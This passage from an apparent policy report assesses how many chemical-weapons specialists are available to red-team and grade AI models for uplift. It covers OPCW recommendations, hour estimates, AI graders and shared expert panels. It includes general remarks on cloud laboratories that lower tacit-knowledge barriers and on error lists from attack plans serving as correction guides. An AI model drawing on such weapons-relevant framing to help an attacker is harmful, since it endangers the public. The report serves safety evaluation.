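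Developers also bring in experts for particular models. More than twelve red-teamed Claude Mythos Preview against Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, according to *Section 2*, an online digest of the model's system card. They gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift. For Mythos 5.1, only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons, and the *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that the company's conclusion depended mostly on human red-teaming. In Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, the chapter on CBRN evaluations has a heading for biological results but none for chemical ones.

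Governments test models too. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the UK's AI Security Institute researches security risks and advises governments on managing advanced AI. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the standards agency NIST. In January 2025, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it drafted guidance on managing the misuse of AI models, including for chemical and biological weapons.

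It is unclear how many chemists these two institutes employ, or how often they ask defence laboratories for help. The laboratories have suitable people, since Dstl at Porton Down and Lawrence Livermore in California both analyse samples for the OPCW, but governments would probably keep much of the laboratories' work on AI models secret. What developers publish therefore gives only a minimum count of the specialists who judge AI chemical weapons risk.

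### The OPCW's working group on AI

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board has followed AI and related fields since 2012, when it noted the growth of chemical databases. In 2024 the OPCW met ten outside AI experts and then co-hosted a conference for 190 people with Morocco. The Director-General also set up a temporary working group, which worked throughout 2025 and reported in March 2026. Its 15 members came from 14 states and included members of the board, academics and people from the technology and chemical industries. They heard 26 presentations, three of them from Secretariat staff.

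Half of the group's 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI, for example to process members' declarations or train inspectors. Those about misuse are fairly modest. The group wants the Secretariat to keep a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical syntheses, and to pay particular attention to tools that anyone can use without an identity check. It also wants a list of warning signs of misuse, which experts from member states could help draw up. It considered measures for those companies too, including "red-flag" tests for dangerous abilities before a model is released.

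The OPCW group acknowledges that the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, but suggests that it could contribute to certification standards. The group also recommends that the OPCW hire data scientists and software engineers, at a time when AI developers are looking for people who understand chemical weapons.

The group's findings on automated laboratories complicate a grader's work. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and machines carry out the experiment. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has identified 15 organisations that run such laboratories. The group thinks these services could reduce the need for tacit knowledge, which has long made the illicit synthesis of chemical warfare agents difficult. A grader who knows only the mistakes people make by hand might therefore underrate a plan that gives the hard part to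 a machine, or overrate it by assuming that the laboratory would accept the order. The group reports that automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research, so few chemists can yet judge this from experience.

### Which skills each step needs

The table matches the six families of expertise to the steps of an evaluation. The matches are judgements based on what each kind of specialist has practised, and nobody has tested them.

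| Step | Most useful skill families | Is experience with agents or munitions necessary? | What a process chemist or toxicologist can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the user and the harm | Production; toxicology; investigation | No, but knowledge of real attacks helps | Judge what training the user needs; estimate injuries |
| Set the baseline | Production; analysis | Rarely | Search the open literature and judge what a beginner could learn from it |
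| Write the tasks | All except perhaps analysis | Yes, for munitions and the handling of agents | Write the tasks on production, scaling up and effects on the body |
| Question the model | Production; munitions; safe handling | Yes, to follow up answers specific to weapons | Follow up answers about reactions, equipment and toxicity |
| Grade the answers | Production; munitions; toxicology; safe handling | Yes, where an error would show only in a real weapon | Grade most of the chemistry and medicine |
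| Set the threshold | Production; toxicology; investigation | Helpful | Judge whether a given score would matter in practice |

The need for weapons experience depends more on which stage of an attack the questions cover than on whether the specialist is writing, asking or grading them. A process chemist can do all three for questions about production, but lacks the expertise to do any of them for questions about how a munition works. Almost nobody in the United States still has experience of making agent in bulk, so even for production there is no ideal judge, and a process chemist from industry is probably the best available.

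Analysts have little to do in these tests, although their skill is the one in most secure supply. They would have more to do if developers also tested whether models help people look for chemical weapons. A blogger writing as osint4cbrne argues in *Mind the Chemical Gap* that existing chemical benchmarks test only whether a model knows about dangerous chemistry, can reason about it or refuses to discuss it, and not whether it could help an analyst spot a secret programme in trade records and satellite images. Former inspectors would be good judges of such a test, but it would measure a benefit of AI, not uplift.

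### An estimate of the hours

The time that experts spend grading written answers in a year is

*H* = *M* × *T* × *A* × *G* × *m* / 60

where *M* is the number of models, *T* the tasks per model, *A* the answers to each task, *G* the graders per answer and *m* the minutes per grading. Models often answer the same question differently, which is why evaluators collect several answers. The values below are assumptions, chosen to be plausible. The last two columns change one assumption at a time and keep the others at their central values.

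| Assumption | Low | Central | High | Hours a year at the low value | Hours a year at the high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 6 | 12 | 40 | 900 | 6,000 |
| Tasks per model | 50 | 100 | 200 | 900 | 3,600 |
| Answers per task | 1 | 3 | 10 | 600 | 6,000 |
| Graders per answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 900 | 2,700 |
| Minutes per grading | 5 | 15 | 60 | 600 | 7,200 |

The central values give 1,800 hours a year, about one full-time job. Doubling any assumption doubles the total, so the assumption with the widest plausible range matters most. Here that is the time per grading, which runs from five minutes for a short answer with a clear rubric to sixty for a long plan that the grader has to check against the literature. The total is 25 hours with every assumption at its low value and 240,000 with every one at its high value. The estimate is therefore useful for seeing what affects the workload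 most, but it can't establish that the world has too few chemists.

The threshold exceedance trial offers a partial check on the central estimate of 150 hours per model. Its chemistry participants produced 182 plans, counting the 45 revised ones separately. At least two technical experts graded each plan, so there were at least 364 gradings, or about 30 for each of the twelve experts. A third technical grader for every plan would have raised the total to 546. Gupta and colleagues do not report how long a grading took. If each took an hour, one model would have required at least 364 hours of the chemical experts' time, well over twice the central estimate. At that rate, twelve such trials a year would take nearly 4,400 hours.

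The formula also leaves out all work except grading. If three chemists each spent a 40-hour week red-teaming each of the 12 models, that would add 1,440 hours. Writing and reviewing 100 good tasks might take 800 hours, at eight hours each, though evaluators could reuse them.

Deadlines may be a bigger problem than the yearly total. A developer that wants 150 hours of grading done in the week before a release needs four people working full time. If the graders are retired or have other jobs, and can each spare ten hours that week, it needs 15 people.

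### Too few people, with other work to do

Three people advised Anthropic on chemical weapons for Mythos 5.1. If one of them had been away on a mission, only two would have been left.

Missions compete for these specialists. In OPCW (2026), a note on the organisation's work against terrorism, the Director-General told members that future missions in Syria would need more staff and money. By then the Secretariat had collected more than 6,000 documents there, besides the boxes the Syrian authorities handed over, and interviewed former chemical weapons experts. Someone who understands weapons programmes has to read those papers and check what the interviewees say.

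The same names also appear in several places. Colonel Günter Povoden of Austria is one of four people whom the OPCW names alongside the subgroups of its AI working group. In February 2025 he also briefed members on chemical security as an expert for a European Union programme on CBRN risks in the Middle East. One example doesn't prove a shortage, but it fits the argument that a few specialists do many of the jobs.

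Developers can also pay well. Anthropic offered $245,000 to $285,000 a year for its chemical weapons post, and OpenAI offered $295,000 to $445,000 for its biological and chemical researcher. Axios concludes that talent is flocking to the private sector instead of government. The job adverts it describes make that plausible, but they do not show where the people hired previously worked.

Two things weaken this argument. First, the trial had twelve technical graders for chemistry, so Anthropic's three may reflect its schedule or need for secrecy more than a shortage of chemists. Second, only part of the work requires weapons experience. If that part is a fifth, the central estimate falls from 1,800 hours to 360, a total of nine working weeks shared among everyone qualified to help.

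Third, the Syria missions and AI evaluation mostly need different people. The missions need inspectors who can work in the field at short notice, while AI evaluation mainly needs chemists, who can work at a desk. The overlap is greatest in production chemistry, because a person who can interpret Syrian production records would also be an excellent judge of whether a model's advice on scaling up would work. There are probably very few such people, and a shortage of them would not show up in an estimate that treats all hours as equal.

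### How far ordinary chemists can replace specialists

Most of an attacker's work before building the weapon is ordinary chemistry, and universities and the chemical industry train far more people in that than evaluators could need. Aum Shinrikyo's chemists made sarin without any background in weapons programmes. If they could do the work, people with similar training should be able to recognise a good description of it. Amazon relied at least partly on this reasoning when it accepted graders with a doctorate and no weapons experience.

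However, a grader who can recognise a good description may still miss the flaw in a bad one. Aum's chemists could find out that a step had failed by trying it, but a grader can only read about it. A good process chemist will probably notice a flaw that concerns a reaction, but may have no reason to suspect one that concerns how an agent behaves in a munition.

The trial contains some evidence that the choice of judge matters. Technical and operational experts read the same plans and estimated the chance that each would lead to the delivery of a weapon. For chemical plans written or revised with the model, the technical experts' average was 11 per cent and the operational experts' was 23 per cent. For mass casualties, the averages were 11 and 19 per cent. Gupta and colleagues used the lower figure in each case, so their published result for both was 11 per cent. The technical experts may have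 seen chemical problems that the operational experts missed, or the operational experts may have known that attackers often find a way round such problems.

Weapons specialists and ordinary chemists might differ in the same way. The trial's safeguard against disagreement would not reveal this difference, because an extra expert joined only when two graders of the same plan disagreed widely. Two organic chemists with the same gap in their knowledge would agree, so no extra expert would review the plan.

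A simple experiment could settle much of this. An evaluator would ask a group of process chemists and a group of people who had worked with agents or munitions to score the same answers, without showing either group the other's scores. If the scores matched for production but not for weaponisation, the evaluator could use the specialists only for weaponisation. Amazon could start with the grades it already has, if it knows which of its twelve experts had weapons experience.

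### Question banks and AI graders

Evaluators can reuse a good question for every new model. If five developers each wrote 100 tasks at eight hours a task, they would use 4,000 hours of experts' time, while one shared set of 100 would take 800. According to the blogger osint4cbrne, ChemSafetyBench already has more than 30,000 prompts about chemical properties, legality and synthesis, and SOSBench has 3,000 across six scientific fields, including chemistry. Evaluators can also reuse human baselines. The blogger cites a risk framework that bases its chemical threshold on experts' average score of 43.3 per cent on the chemistry section of WMDP, so the developer using it did not have to recruit new experts.

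Question banks become less useful, though, as models improve and public questions end up in training data. They also cover the easier judgements best. For harder ones, such as whether Mythos 5.1 reached CB-2, Anthropic relied mostly on people. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found no automated test for that threshold newer than one from May 2026, which concerned the design of RNA sequences, a task in biology rather than chemistry.

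AI graders could save more time than question banks, because grading must be repeated for every model. Gupta and colleagues say that relying on human experts significantly constrains cost and scale. They suggest that an AI system could score plans first and experts could then check its scores. They warn that such a system would need careful calibration against fully human grading, and they don't report how well an AI grader agrees with chemists. Until that agreement is measured on chemical plans, nobody can say how much expert time the method would safely save, since good agreement on biology or school chemistry would not be enough.

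Measuring agreement also takes some care. Suppose that experts judge 100 answers and find 10 of them dangerous. An AI grader also flags 10, but only five are the same. The two agree on 90 answers out of 100, which sounds good, yet the AI grader has missed half of the dangerous ones. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.90, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For safety, the share of dangerous answers the AI grader catches matters even more than kappa.

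An AI grader that passed such a test could save experts a lot of time. In the central estimate, the models give 3,600 answers a year. Two experts checking a random fifth of these would need 360 hours, instead of 1,800 for all of them, plus time for any other answers the AI grader flagged. The experts should score their sample before they see the AI's scores, because they may otherwise go along with the AI.

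An AI grader may still have the same gaps in its knowledge as the model it grades. Two models that learned from similar documents may share a mistaken idea about a step that nobody described correctly in print, and the grader would then confidently approve the error. This is a serious concern for chemical weapons because much of the practical knowledge was never published. AI graders are therefore most useful where experts have written down what a good answer contains, and least useful on the questions for which specialists are scarcest.

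### Retired specialists on a retainer

A retainer is a regular fee that keeps someone available for occasional work. It would suit retired plant engineers and former inspectors who no longer want a full-time job or aren't fit for missions. Twenty people working 50 hours a year each would supply 1,000 hours, nearly three times the 360 hours that require weapons experience in the central estimate. At $200 an hour, they would cost $200,000 a year, less than the bottom of the salary range for Anthropic's post. To meet a deadline, they could provide 200 hours in a week by working ten hours each.

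These figures leave out the cost of security checks and of a secure place to read the answers. The scheme would also need to start soon, while many workers from the last two American plants are still in touch with their former employers. Their knowledge will fade or go out of date unless the scheme includes some practical work, such as an occasional course with a team that recovers old munitions.

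### Shared panels

Several developers could share one panel of experts. The panel would see many models, so it could notice improvements in a new one that a developer's own three advisers might miss. It would also apply one standard to competing companies. The Frontier Model Forum, which includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, could organise the panel, since it already exists partly to share information on safety.

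A panel that developers pay for may hesitate to give them bad news, so a government institute would be a better host. Using a single panel instead of separate ones also means that if its members all misjudge the same step, every developer's result will be wrong in the same direction. Regularly bringing in new members and sending some answers to a second group would reduce that risk, but would require more experts.

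### A role for the OPCW

The OPCW could not start judging AI models immediately because it lacks the mandate and the money. Some member states would probably also object to its staff handling detailed weapons advice, and AI companies might not want to show unreleased models to an organisation of 193 states.

It could more easily test the evaluation teams. As in its proficiency tests for laboratories, it could send each team a set of answers from AI models in which specialists had already found the errors, and score how many the team caught. This would fit the working group's suggestion about certification standards and show whether a team of ordinary chemists does as well as one with weapons specialists. The answers would have to be useless to an attacker even after correction, which limits how realistic the set could be.

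### Better records

Some improvements need no new institution. Under the guidelines for the threshold exceedance trial, technical experts did not have to say which steps of a plan were missing or wrong. This saved time, but hundreds of expert readings produced scores with no record of the reasons for them. With those reasons, Amazon could have written a better rubric or calibrated an AI grader. A list of errors in attack plans is also a guide to correcting them, so a developer would have to store it as securely as the plans.

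Developers could publish, without that risk, how many chemists judged the results, how many of them had worked with agents or munitions, how much time they had and how often they disagreed. McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard already covers who graded the answers and how far they agreed. Adding the graders' practical experience and the minutes they spent to that standard would replace the guesses in the estimate above with real figures.
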